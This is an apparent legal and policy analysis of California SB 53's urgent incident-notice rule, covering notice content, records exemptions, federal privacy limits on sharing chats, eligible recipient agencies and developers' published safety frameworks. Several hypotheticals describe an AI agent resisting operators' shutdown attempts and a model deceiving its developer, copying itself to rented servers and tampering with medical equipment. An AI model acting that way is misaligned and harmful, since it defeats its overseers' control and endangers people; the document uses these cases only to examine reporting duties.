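In a 24-hour notice, the developer only has to "disclose that incident", and a phone call would be enough. The notice doesn't have to include the four items required in a Cal OES report (date, reasons, short description, and whether internal use was involved). Cal OES's web page on the reporting system, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't mention the 24-hour notice, so it offers no form for one.

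This freedom is sensible in an emergency, when filling in a form could waste time. But a developer that used the four items as a template would give a poor warning. It might report that on 3 June an AI agent at a water treatment plant kept running after its operators tried to stop it, that a worker suffered burns, that this was a loss of control causing bodily injury, and that the incident didn't involve internal use. A dispatcher wouldn't know which plant it was or whether the agent was still running. The four items also don't include the developer's name or a phone number.

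Someone who had to respond would want to know:

- who is calling, and which engineer can answer questions through the night;
- where the danger is, who is exposed to it, and whether it is getting worse;
- the identity and location of any suspect, or at least the account details and internet address;
- what the model has done so far and what it could do next;
- what the developer has already done, such as closing an account, which might alert the suspect;
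- how sure the developer is, and what evidence it has saved;
- what it wants the agency to do.

The developer often won't have all of this. When another business builds a product on a model, the developer may know that business but not the person using the product. If thieves are running a stolen copy on their own computers, the developer may not see anything they do with it.

A notice written within 24 hours will sometimes be wrong. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That should cover an honest mistake in an emergency. But the act gives no general immunity for sending a notice, so if a developer wrongly names a customer to the police, the customer could still try to sue. California's Civil Code protects most honest reports to police from defamation claims, though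 not from every kind of lawsuit.

A developer that learns more after filing its initial report "may file an amended report", but doesn't have to. This provision appears to be meant for reports to Cal OES, since a phone call isn't "filed", and there is no equivalent rule for correcting an urgent notice. If a developer tells the police that it has shut down a dangerous agent and then finds a second copy running, it has discovered a new imminent danger, so a new 24-hour period should begin. If it has only found a better address for a suspect, the act doesn't require a follow-up call.

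### Who may see it

The California Public Records Act lets anyone ask to see the records of state and local agencies, with many exemptions. SB 53 adds an exemption for a critical safety incident report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services". The Legislature reasoned that releasing these reports could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident".

That reason applies at least as strongly to a notice about a danger in progress, but the exemption doesn't mention notices sent to other agencies. The July draft had the same gap, because it protected only reports to the Attorney General. If a developer sends its notice to an agency other than Cal OES, whether the notice is protected depends on older exemptions, which vary by agency.

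| Who holds the notice | Main protection from public requests | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | SB 53's own exemption | Cal OES may withhold the report, but the exemption doesn't forbid releasing it |
| Police or sheriff | Exemption for complaints, investigations and intelligence information | Police must usually release basic facts about an incident |
| County health department | Medical privacy, files compiled for law enforcement or licensing, or a balancing test | None of these clearly fits a warning from an AI company |
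| A federal agency | Exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act | California's public-records law doesn't apply |

The police exemption is fairly strong. In *Haynie v. Superior Court* (2001), the state Supreme Court held that it covers records of an investigation even without a definite prospect of prosecution. But the investigation must concern whether someone has broken the law or may do so. If a model malfunctioned and police suspected no offender, their file might fall outside that part of the exemption and would then have to qualify as a complaint or as intelligence. Even when a file is protected, police generally have to disclose the time, place and factual circumstances of the incident, unless this would endanger someone or the investigation. So a local reporter could learn that an AI company had reported a danger, and roughly what it was.

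A health department has a weaker case for withholding its file if it opened the file to control an outbreak, because it didn't compile it for law enforcement. It could withhold patients' details on privacy grounds, but to withhold the rest it might have to show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. It couldn't be sure how a judge would rule on that.

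Even the protection at Cal OES is slightly narrower than its web page suggests. On that page, Cal OES invites developers to submit incident reports "confidentially". The statute uses that word for summaries of the risks from models a company uses internally, and it limits access to reports related to internal use to Cal OES staff who need them. For other incident reports, it provides only the public-records exemption. Cal OES and the Attorney General must also "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing reports on, but that requirement does not apply to a police department that took an urgent call.

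### Passing on what a user wrote

If the danger comes from a person, the most useful part of a notice may be that person's conversations with the model. The main federal obstacle to sharing them is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Act covers electronic communication services, such as email providers, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that these providers generally may not disclose the contents of their users' communications.

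Under an emergency exception in section 2702(b)(8) of Title 18, a provider may give the contents of communications to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A parallel exception covers account records, such as a name or billing address. OpenAI (2025) uses much the same test in its policy on law enforcement requests.

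This test is so close to the trigger in SB 53 that a developer required to give notice should almost always be free to include the relevant messages. The federal exception is wider because it applies even if nobody has been hurt yet. But the exception only permits disclosure. SB 53 requires the developer to report the incident, and neither law requires it to hand over the conversation.

The exception also covers only communications relating to the emergency, so it doesn't justify sending someone's entire chat history. It allows disclosure only to a "governmental entity", which means a federal, state or local body in the United States. The exception lets a developer send an attacker's messages to the county sheriff, but not to the private hospital under attack or a foreign police force. The developer could still warn the hospital that an attack was under way, as long as it didn't reveal what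 the user had written.

The 15-day report is harder to justify, because the emergency may be over by the time the developer files it, and the exception with it. Leaving out the transcript may not solve the problem, because federal law defines the contents of a communication to include information about its "substance, purport, or meaning", which could cover a paraphrase. SB 53 can't authorise what federal law forbids, and by its own terms it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. Unless the user has consented or another exception applies, the safest course is to describe what the model did and its effects, without recounting what the user asked for. This problem doesn't arise if a model deceived its developer during internal work, because the logs contain no customer's messages.

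All of this assumes that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, which isn't settled. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. She writes that for more than 20 years courts have treated data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of communications, and a prompt looks much like a query. The federal government seems to agree, since a Homeland Security agent cited the act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn admits the agent may have copied the language from an email warrant.

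The argument that the act doesn't cover chatbots rests on its old definitions. An email provider carries messages between other people, while a chatbot company is arguably one side of the conversation. In a 2005 case about JetBlue, a federal court in New York held that an airline didn't become a communication service by running a website. The rules for remote computing services also assume that a company may use the data only for storage and processing, but many AI companies use conversations to improve their models. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the act because they used customers' content for their own business purposes. The state Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling, so it isn't a safe guide by itself. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026), panelists at a 2026 privacy conference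 thought that the act probably covers many chatbots but accepted that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

This dispute matters less for the 24-hour notice than for the 15-day report, warnings to private victims, and what the police can demand after the first call. The emergency exception is available for the notice if the act covers the developer, and otherwise the act doesn't bar disclosure. Receiving a notice doesn't entitle the police to the rest of the account. As Pfefferkorn notes, OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives user content to law enforcement on request, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

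California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, in force since 2016, mostly regulates the agency that receives the data. Its definition of a service provider includes a company that stores users' electronic communications, so it probably covers chatbots more easily than the federal act does. It lets a provider volunteer information if no other law prohibits it. The agency must then destroy the information within 90 days unless it has consent, a court order or another listed ground for keeping it.

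An agency that obtains electronic information in an emergency must explain the emergency to a judge and seek approval within three court days. If the judge finds that there was no emergency, the agency must destroy what it obtained. It must normally notify the person it was investigating by the same deadline, although a judge can allow a delay. The wording of these rules seems broad enough to include information that a company volunteered. They apply to a sheriff or a county health department, but not to the FBI. A local agency that has never received a warning from an AI company could easily miss a requirement while dealing with the danger.

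### When a federal rule can take the section's place

SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's incident-reporting section. The federal document must set reporting standards that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The statute requires both conditions, although Morrison Foerster's summary joins them with "or." The federal document doesn't have to require developers to send any reports to California.

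A developer can comply through a designated federal document only after declaring to Cal OES that it intends to do so. It then satisfies the state section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and it violates SB 53 if it falls short. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable against a large developer that opted in. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation, which Cal OES must do if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

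The substitution applies to the whole section, including the 24-hour notice. Cal OES might accept a federal rule with one deadline and one recipient in Washington as substantially equivalent, and a developer that followed it would no longer owe a separate SB 53 notice to a California sheriff. Cal OES could avoid this by refusing to designate any rule that lacks an urgent channel. The statute doesn't expressly require that, though a rule that allowed several days to report a threat to life would be hard to call equivalent. The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, for instance, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious cyber incidents, and it isn't aimed at harm from AI models in general.

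In May 2026, Cal OES listed no designated federal rule on its page about the act. A designation requires a formal regulation, so developers should be able to find any designation in the state's rulemaking records before they rely on it.

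## Which agencies would receive a notice?

SB 53 lets the developer choose who receives the 24-hour notice and doesn't provide a list of agencies or a telephone number. If a person is about to hurt others, the natural choice is the police where the victims are. For a pathogen, it is the FBI or a county health officer, and for a cyberattack, the FBI or the state's cybersecurity center. There is no obvious choice if the danger comes from a model that nobody controls.

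### Three tests for a recipient

Under section 22757.13, the recipient of a notice must be an authority, have jurisdiction, and be appropriate to the nature of the incident.

The act doesn't define "authority". In ordinary legal use, the word means a public body with official powers. That excludes the hospital under attack, the cloud company hosting the model and any industry association, though calling them might be useful. It also excludes the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a nonprofit service that warns state and local governments about cyberattacks. A company could easily mistake MS-ISAC for an authority, because *Training & Awareness Programs* (2024), a flyer from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), puts it in the same list of contacts as two federal agencies.

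The act gives law enforcement agencies and public safety agencies as examples of authorities. It doesn't define "public safety agency", but California's 911 statute uses the term for the part of a public body that provides firefighting, police, medical or other emergency services. A county health department might fall outside that definition, but it would still qualify as an authority because the two kinds of agency are only examples.

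Jurisdiction is the legal power to deal with a matter, and it is limited by place and subject. A sheriff deals with most crimes within one county, and the FBI works across the whole country but only on federal matters. Read strictly, the words "with jurisdiction" describe only the two examples, so a lawyer could argue that a health department doesn't need any. This would rarely make a difference, because an agency without jurisdiction usually wouldn't be appropriate to the incident anyway. A health officer in San Diego, for example, can do very little about an outbreak in Sacramento.

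The third test prevents a company from sending every warning to the agency it knows best, but it doesn't require the company to choose the most suitable one. If someone releases a poison gas, the fire department, the police and the health department are all appropriate. Because the act requires notice to only "an authority", telling one of them would satisfy the law, though a real emergency might well require telling all three.

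### When the danger is somewhere else

Suppose a company in San Francisco discovers that its AI agent has attacked a hospital in Fresno, where one patient has died and others are at risk. The San Francisco police are probably the wrong agency to notify, because state law gives police officers power mainly over crimes committed in the city or county that employs them. California's computer crime statute treats someone who breaks into a computer from a distance as having acted in both places, so the San Francisco police might have authority if the intruder was in San Francisco, but not just because the company's head office is there. The Fresno police are therefore the safer choice.

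Reaching the right local agency takes some preparation. The telephone network routes 911 calls by the caller's location, so an engineer in San Francisco who dials 911 about an emergency in Fresno will reach San Francisco's dispatchers. They may be able to transfer the call, but calling the Fresno dispatch center's ordinary number would be quicker. California has 58 sheriffs and more than 300 city police departments, and a company can't know in advance which of them it will need.

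The same reasoning applies outside California, because the notice rule is not limited to dangers in the state or to Californian agencies. If the hospital is in Ohio, a call to the local police force with jurisdiction there should satisfy the act.

A federal agency can also qualify, because the notice rule doesn't specify a level of government. The Legislature did specify one elsewhere in SB 53. The whistleblower chapter protects employees who go to "a federal authority", and the rule on passing on reports refers separately to the federal government and to state agencies. The FBI is a proper recipient whenever the incident may involve a federal crime, which includes most computer intrusions and the making of biological or chemical weapons. It is also the sensible choice when the developer has only an internet address and doesn't know where the suspect or victims are. The FBI has less of a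 role in ordinary violence, since most murders and assaults are state crimes.

It is less clear whether a foreign agency could receive the notice. If the patients are in Lyon, the French police have jurisdiction and are plainly appropriate, and the text doesn't exclude them. But the act's findings describe reporting "to the government", which suggests that the Legislature meant American authorities. The federal privacy exception for emergencies covers only American government bodies, so the developer couldn't safely send the French police a user's messages. The best course would be to tell the French police what the model is doing and give the full account to the FBI, which has agents in many American embassies who work with foreign police.

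SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal agency hired a company to run a model on secret work, and the contract forbade the company to discuss failures with anyone outside the federal government, the company couldn't call a sheriff. But the act requires notice to only one suitable authority, so the company could probably comply with both the contract and the act by telling the FBI. In that case there would be no strict conflict, and the company would still owe the notice.

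### Matching the danger to an agency

The table lists the most likely recipients for each type of danger. It covers only critical safety incidents, which do not include, for example, a shooting planned with a chatbot.

| Danger | Agency | Legal role | How it takes urgent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | City police or county sheriff | Responds to emergencies and investigates crimes in its area | 911, or the dispatch center's ordinary number for callers elsewhere |
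| Violence | FBI | Investigates federal crimes anywhere in the country | National tip line, or a field office (Los Angeles, Sacramento, San Diego and San Francisco in California) |
| Biological or chemical | County health officer | Controls disease and other health hazards in the county | Telephone, mainly for doctors and laboratories |
| Biological or chemical | California Department of Public Health | Supports and coordinates local health departments | Telephone, with a duty officer outside office hours |
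| Biological or chemical | Local hazardous-materials team, often part of the fire department | Identifies and contains dangerous substances | 911 |
| Biological or chemical | FBI weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator | Handles suspected biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats for a field office | Through the field office |
| Cyberattack | Cal-CSIC | Coordinates the state's response to cyber incidents and helps the police investigate them | Telephone and e-mail |
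| Cyberattack | FBI | Investigates computer crime | Field office. It also has an online complaint form, which is a poor choice for an emergency |
| Cyberattack | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security | Helps organisations defend their networks, but doesn't investigate crimes | Telephone and online form |
| Model outside its developer's control | No obvious recipient | None specific to this danger | None |

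For a biological danger, the choice of agency depends on whether the developer knows of a suspect or of sick people. A suspect with a pathogen is a matter for the FBI, and the coordinator in its nearest field office is probably the best single contact, because the job includes working with local health departments and hazardous-materials teams. If people are already ill, the county health officer needs to know as well. Berkeley, Long Beach and Pasadena have their own health departments, so the county may be the wrong contact for cases there. Health officers are used to urgent calls from doctors who have seen a patient or laboratories that have tested a sample, but a call from an AI company about somebody's conversations would be new to them.

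Unlike with SB 53, California has already decided who should be notified of chemical accidents. A business that handles a hazardous material must "immediately report any release or threatened release", according to the rule as quoted by Contra Costa Health. ESCI EnviroServices' training slides, *Spill & Release Reporting* (2025), list the recipients as the local agency that runs the hazardous-materials program, the Cal OES warning center and, if necessary, 911.

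Unlike SB 53, this rule covers a threatened release, requires an immediate report, and specifies whom to call. If an AI agent opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant, the plant's owner has the duty to report. The AI developer normally isn't a handler of the chemicals, so the rule wouldn't bind it, but it would risk little by calling the same agencies.

Cal-CSIC looks like the natural recipient within the state government for notice of a cyberattack. Its founding statute, published by FindLaw, requires it to run a Cyber Incident Response Team, which leads the response to cyber threats together with public and private organisations across California. The team must also assist the law enforcement agencies "with primary jurisdiction" over cybercrime, which implies that another agency would run the criminal investigation. Cal-CSIC should still count as an authority with jurisdiction, since responding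 to these incidents is its legal duty. It would be a weaker choice for an attack outside California, such as one on a hospital in Ohio.

The FBI is the safest agency to notify about a cyberattack anywhere in the country, and Cal-CSIC is a good second one if the victims are in California. CISA can help a hospital restore its systems, but it has no general power over private networks and no criminal investigators. It is debatable whether CISA has "jurisdiction" over an attack, so a careful developer wouldn't notify only CISA.

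### A model that nobody controls

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has deceived it, copied itself to rented servers in three states and begun tampering with medical equipment. Because of the tampering, the developer can start by treating the event as a cyberattack and calling the FBI and the police near the affected hospitals.

That works because the model is doing something that a human criminal might do. It works less well if the model has only hidden its activities and kept running, and the developer is alarmed by what it may do next. The police look for a person who has committed a crime, and there may be no such person. A health officer has no role until there is a health hazard. A federal office that tests AI models would understand the problem much better than a police department, but its testing agreements with developers don't give it jurisdiction over a model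 that has escaped.

A developer in this position should probably call the FBI, which can at least investigate whether a person is behind the intrusion, and Cal-CSIC, which covers cyber incidents whether or not they are crimes, though neither agency is a perfect fit. State officials seem to have recognised part of the problem. Their November 2026 recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would let the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. An agency with that power would be the obvious recipient of a notice.

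### The SB 53 portal and Cal-CSIC

A developer looking for official instructions would probably start with the portal for ordinary incident reports. Cal OES's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, in the Cal-CSIC section of its website, has a link and a QR code for this secure portal, where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Developers can also use it to submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The page quotes the provision on those summaries in full and links to the text of the act.

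The page didn't mention the 24-hour notice in May 2026, and by August Cal OES still hadn't added anything about urgent cases. The page didn't advise developers to call someone if a life was in danger, give a telephone number for SB 53 or explain how often staff check new submissions. A developer that sent an urgent warning through the portal on a Saturday night would have no reason to think anyone would read it before Monday.

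Cal-CSIC takes telephone calls. On a separate page about cyberattacks, Cal OES asks people to report cyber incidents to (916) 636-2997 or by e-mail. The 2024 flyer gives a different number, so a company that wrote its emergency plan a few years ago should check that the number in it is current.

It isn't clear whether someone answers the current number at night. A list of services that Cal-CSIC updated in May 2026 describes a Cyber Operations Center that coordinates incident response and acts as the continuing point of contact for those affected. But the only service it describes as round-the-clock is the MS-ISAC security operations center, which serves government members. Cal-CSIC may well have staff on call, but a developer should confirm this before an incident.

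In August 2026 Governor Newsom expanded Cal-CSIC's role by ordering a new AI Cyber Defense Program inside it, to use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), describes developers as reporting certain incidents "to the state" under SB 53, but omits the notice to another authority.

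All this makes Cal-CSIC a reasonable place to report an AI-driven cyberattack, but a less natural one to report a pathogen. Cal OES says the center exists to reduce cyber threats and attacks, so a developer reporting a pathogen would be relying on its analysts to recognise a biological emergency and find the right people to handle it.

### The State Warning Center

Another Cal OES office, the California State Warning Center, looks better suited to urgent calls. It receives reports of emergencies and alerts the agencies that need to respond. An official description, CalAlerts' *Attachment A*, calls it the state's official point of contact for emergency notifications and says it is staffed 24 hours a day, every day of the year. That document is old enough to use a name for Cal OES that the state dropped in 2013. But *Shining a Spotlight on Staff*, a more recent Cal OES profile of a center employee,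 still describes the center as working around the clock and alerting all levels of government.

The center already takes reports from private companies. Chemical handlers report spills to it, nuclear plants report accidents, and the operator of the state's power grid calls when reserves run low. The center stays in contact with warning points in every county, and it can reach police and sheriffs' departments over the state's law enforcement network. These connections would solve the problem of the hospital in Fresno, because a developer could make one call and let the center find the local agency.

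The description lists 19 subjects on which the center sends out information, including terrorist threats, radiological incidents, foreign animal diseases and runaway trains. AI incidents and cyberattacks aren't on the list. The list is explicitly incomplete, so the center wouldn't have to turn away a call about an AI incident. But its staff may have no instructions for handling one, and a developer reading about SB 53 on the Cal OES website wouldn't learn that they could call the center.

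As part of Cal OES, the center is arguably a public safety agency, and it has statewide responsibilities. It would probably be an appropriate agency to notify about a danger that is widespread or that the developer can't locate. If the developer knows the address, it should call the local police directly, because calling the center first only adds a step.

### Fusion centers

A fusion center is an office where federal, state and local agencies share information about threats. California has a statewide center, the State Threat Assessment Center in Sacramento, and several regional ones. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fusion Center Locations and Contact Information*, in a version archived in 2016, lists the statewide center as California's "primary" fusion center. It also lists regional centers, including ones for Los Angeles, Orange County and the San Francisco Bay Area.

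The Bay Area center, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the area it covers. That area is the federal Northern District of California, which runs up the coast from Monterey County to the Oregon border and includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley. NCRIC opened in 2007, and its work includes training private companies to spot signs of terrorist planning and helping them respond to cyber incidents.

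NCRIC has set up its urgent services for other agencies. According to its *Law Enforcement Partnership Program*, a duty officer is available at all hours to support incident commanders and public safety agencies. Its online system for reporting suspicious activity is only for "non-urgent tips and leads" from law enforcement members, who must pass a background review and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The program page lists no way for an AI company to report an emergency at night.

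It is also doubtful whether a fusion center is an authority with jurisdiction. It analyzes information and passes it on, but its member agencies are the ones with the power to arrest someone or search a building. A developer would do better to call the police or the FBI and suggest that they involve the fusion center. A Fresno detective who has never dealt with an AI company could learn a lot from analysts who work near several.

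### Has Cal OES published any guidance?

Cal OES does not appear to have published any guidance on the 24-hour notice. The California Department of Technology, which has to recommend updates to some of the act's definitions, tells people to report critical safety incidents to Cal-CSIC and doesn't mention urgent cases either. Like Brookings, CalMatters (2025) wrote as though both reports go to the state.

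Under an earlier version of the bill, each large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol explaining how it would respond to a critical safety incident, including "who the large developer will notify" and when, as *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* describes (Bennett, 2025). The enacted law requires only that a large developer's published framework describe how it approaches identifying and responding to such incidents, which a company can do without naming any agency. The change was a loss, because a published plan would have given the agencies named in it a chance to object, or at least to expect a notice.

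Cal OES could fill some of the gap by posting a paragraph of advice and a telephone number on its website, though it might not be able to make developers follow the advice. SB 53 expressly authorises it to adopt regulations only to designate a federal substitute for the state's reporting rules, and California law stops agencies from enforcing general rules that they haven't formally adopted as regulations. Most companies would probably follow the advice anyway, because doing so would put them in a strong position if anyone later questioned their choice of recipient.

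Cities and counties have even less power to require notices, because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, couldn't pass an ordinance requiring AI companies to send urgent notices to its police department, though it could publish a phone number and invite them to call voluntarily.

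State officials are still working on how to handle incident information, but mostly on questions other than who should receive it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, includes the sorting of incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. One of its writers has since moved to Cal OES. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued in September 2026, the Governor of California asked for recommendations on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases of lost control. The order didn't address who should receive an urgent notice. Widening the definition without settling this would increase the number of notices with no obvious recipient.

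By 1 January 2027, Cal-CSIC must produce a playbook for sharing information about cyber threats between the cybersecurity and AI communities. It must include mandatory procedures for companies that provide AI services to the state, covering threats and vulnerabilities in those services, and it may include voluntary procedures for others. Cal-CSIC could use the voluntary procedures to tell developers whom to call about a cyberattack, but a playbook on cyber threats would be of little use in an incident involving a nerve agent.

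### Where the information goes next

Choosing the wrong agency would matter less if agencies reliably passed warnings on to one another. SB 53 allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but it doesn't require them to, and the list doesn't include local agencies.

Suppose the company in San Francisco reports the attack on the Fresno hospital through the portal, and someone at Cal OES reads the report that night. A cautious lawyer might hesitate to let Cal OES alert the Fresno police, because courts often treat a list of permitted recipients as excluding everyone else. If the model escaped during internal use at the company, the lawyer would have a second worry, because the act limits access to reports on internal use to personnel with a "specific need to know".

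Neither worry should keep Cal OES from calling the police. The act doesn't forbid sharing with local agencies, and a court told to construe it liberally would be reluctant to find an implied ban that put patients at risk. Cal-CSIC's own statute requires it to share information with local agencies and to warn government bodies about cyberattacks. Police officers trying to protect the patients also clearly have a specific need to know. Cal OES can also describe the danger to the police by telephone without sending them the report. It would help if Cal OES settled this in advance, so that it doesn't have to seek a legal opinion during an attack.

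A police department, health officer or FBI field office that receives a 24-hour notice may not pass it on to Cal OES either, because SB 53 does not require it to. Cal OES may hear of a large emergency anyway, because local governments notify the State Warning Center when existing rules require it or when they expect to need the state's help. But the message might describe a failure of hospital computers without mentioning an AI model, and a police department might never pass on a warning about a single suspect. The developer probably still owes the 15-day report, in which case Cal OES will learn of the incident that way, perhaps two weeks later.

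On paper, a warning has the best chance of reaching other agencies through Cal-CSIC. By law, the center includes representatives of the FBI, the Secret Service, the Department of Homeland Security, the Highway Patrol, the State Threat Assessment Center, the state Attorney General's office and the state's health agency. It also places liaison officers in the fusion centers to exchange incident reports. In May 2026, the center said the procedures for this arrangement were still being developed.

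The coming playbook could even make sharing harder. The same statute makes technical information about cyber threats confidential when a company shares it through the playbook, and allows only approved state employees and state contractors to receive it. That would reassure a company worried about its secrets, but Fresno police officers and FBI agents are neither state employees nor state contractors. A developer that used the playbook to report an attack on the hospital should therefore also call the police itself.

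## How do AI companies decide to warn the police, and what becomes of such warnings?

An AI company may warn the police because SB 53 requires a 24-hour notice, or because it has decided on its own to report a dangerous user. The largest developers have published very little about how they would handle the required notice. They have more practice at reporting users, but in June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over violent content and decided not to tell the police. Eight months later the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

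### What the companies have published

Each large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers its response to critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty, but the Attorney General has little to enforce if the framework's promises are vague.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the framework xAI (2026) put into effect in June each devote a sentence or two to notifying the authorities.

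| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Response teams working under an internal incident plan | Unnamed reviewers, through "legal, compliance, and safety reviews" | "Risk owners" watch for incidents, but nobody in particular decides whom to call |
| What the company promises | To report to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines" | That it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" | To give "relevant authorities" a copy of its incident report by the legal deadline |
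| Mention of a 24-hour notice | None | None in the provisions on governance and disclosure | None |
| Agency named | None | None in those provisions | None |

OpenAI promises to report to the appropriate authorities by the legal deadline, which the statute already requires. It also describes the steps before a report. Staff may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator or the press. They judge whether it counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and they alert the right people inside the company. Response teams then look for the cause and contain the damage. Reporting to outsiders comes last and uses information from "the investigation and remediation phase".

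That order suits the 15-day report much better than the 24-hour notice. If an AI agent is loose in a hospital network, the investigation will still be under way when the 24 hours run out, and remediation may not have started. Nothing in the framework stops OpenAI from calling the police earlier. The company also says it considers whether other outreach is "advisable", and its section on security promises round-the-clock incident response. Still, an employee who followed the published steps in order could easily call too late.

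The framework makes a legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with SB 53. That may help the Attorney General decide whom to sue, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs permission to call the FBI overnight.

xAI's promise restates the statute too, and it replaced a more interesting one. In its earlier framework, dated December 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that on learning of an imminent threat it "may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies". It included any agency that might help to prevent or limit the harm. The June 2026 version has no such sentence. The older wording was weak, since the company "may" have notified the police only if it thought a call was warranted, while SB 53 says it "shall" disclose. But whoever wrote it was at least thinking about police officers and about stopping an attack. The newer promise is firmer and covers only what the law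 already demands. A "copy of the incident report" also sounds like paperwork for Cal OES, since in an emergency there may be no report to copy yet.

Google DeepMind's promise applies in a different situation, when the company judges that a model has reached a "critical capability level", meaning it could do severe harm without safeguards, and that this poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. The company offers to share information about the model's characteristics, test results and planned safeguards. A government office that evaluates AI models could use all of this, but a county sheriff could do little with it. The promise also wouldn't cover a model that injured someone without reaching one of these levels.

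Meta's approach resembles Google DeepMind's in this respect. Meta announced an updated framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The thresholds in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* depend on how much a model would contribute to a catastrophe. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company applies a fixed list of measures. Staff can use this rule to decide how to treat a dangerous model, but not to decide whom to call after a model has hurt someone.

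Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from the voluntary policy it has had since 2023. In its announcement, Anthropic says the compliance framework covers how it responds to safety incidents, but doesn't mention a decision-maker, the 24-hour deadline or an agency. According to the company's transparency hub, employees have "an emergency alerting and response system" for incidents in which someone may be using its services to do harm. Employees can therefore alert colleagues quickly, but somebody still has to decide whether to tell the police.

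Outside reviewers have noticed the same weakness. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the five companies' updated frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave companies' frameworks a median score of only 20% for risk governance. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, a larger gap than in any other part of risk management. One explanation in the paper is that companies can already borrow governance practices from older industries. If so, the novelty of AI does not easily explain the low scores.

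Another difficulty is that companies tend to treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one job. *Issue Brief on Info Sharing, Incident Reporting, Incident Response* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, warns against confusing the three because mechanisms that mix them may suit none of them. SB 53, for example, puts the 24-hour notice in a section on incident reporting, so companies write about it in the language of reports and deadlines, although its purpose is to help somebody respond.

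A company with a vague published framework may still have a detailed internal plan. OpenAI's may well contain names, telephone numbers and a rule about who can call without waiting for a lawyer. Companies have decent reasons to keep some of this private, since a published list of contacts would help pranksters and anyone trying to impersonate the company. But publishing a sentence such as "the safety lead on duty may call the FBI or local police at once, without legal approval" would give the agencies some idea of what to expect without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

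### Reporting a dangerous user

AI companies refer users to the police under standards they write themselves. SB 53 has almost no effect on these referrals because it doesn't cover a user's planned shooting. Federal privacy law permits referrals in emergencies but doesn't require them.

OpenAI described its practice in an August 2025 post about users in distress. When its systems detect someone who seems to be planning to hurt others, they pass the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may" refer the case to the police. OpenAI said at the time that it wasn't referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

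OpenAI loosened this standard in February 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Reviewers can now refer a user to the police even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a date, as long as other signs suggest violence may be close. OpenAI also said experts in mental health and behaviour would help with difficult cases. The company still decides case by case and must still judge how near the danger is.

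Anthropic's standard is more open-ended. Under a privacy policy in effect since July 2026, the company can give conversations to the police on its own initiative, based on a "good faith belief" that disclosure is warranted, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website. It doesn't need a subpoena, warrant or court order. Users have little idea of when the company would do this, because two reviewers acting in good faith could reach opposite decisions about the same conversation.

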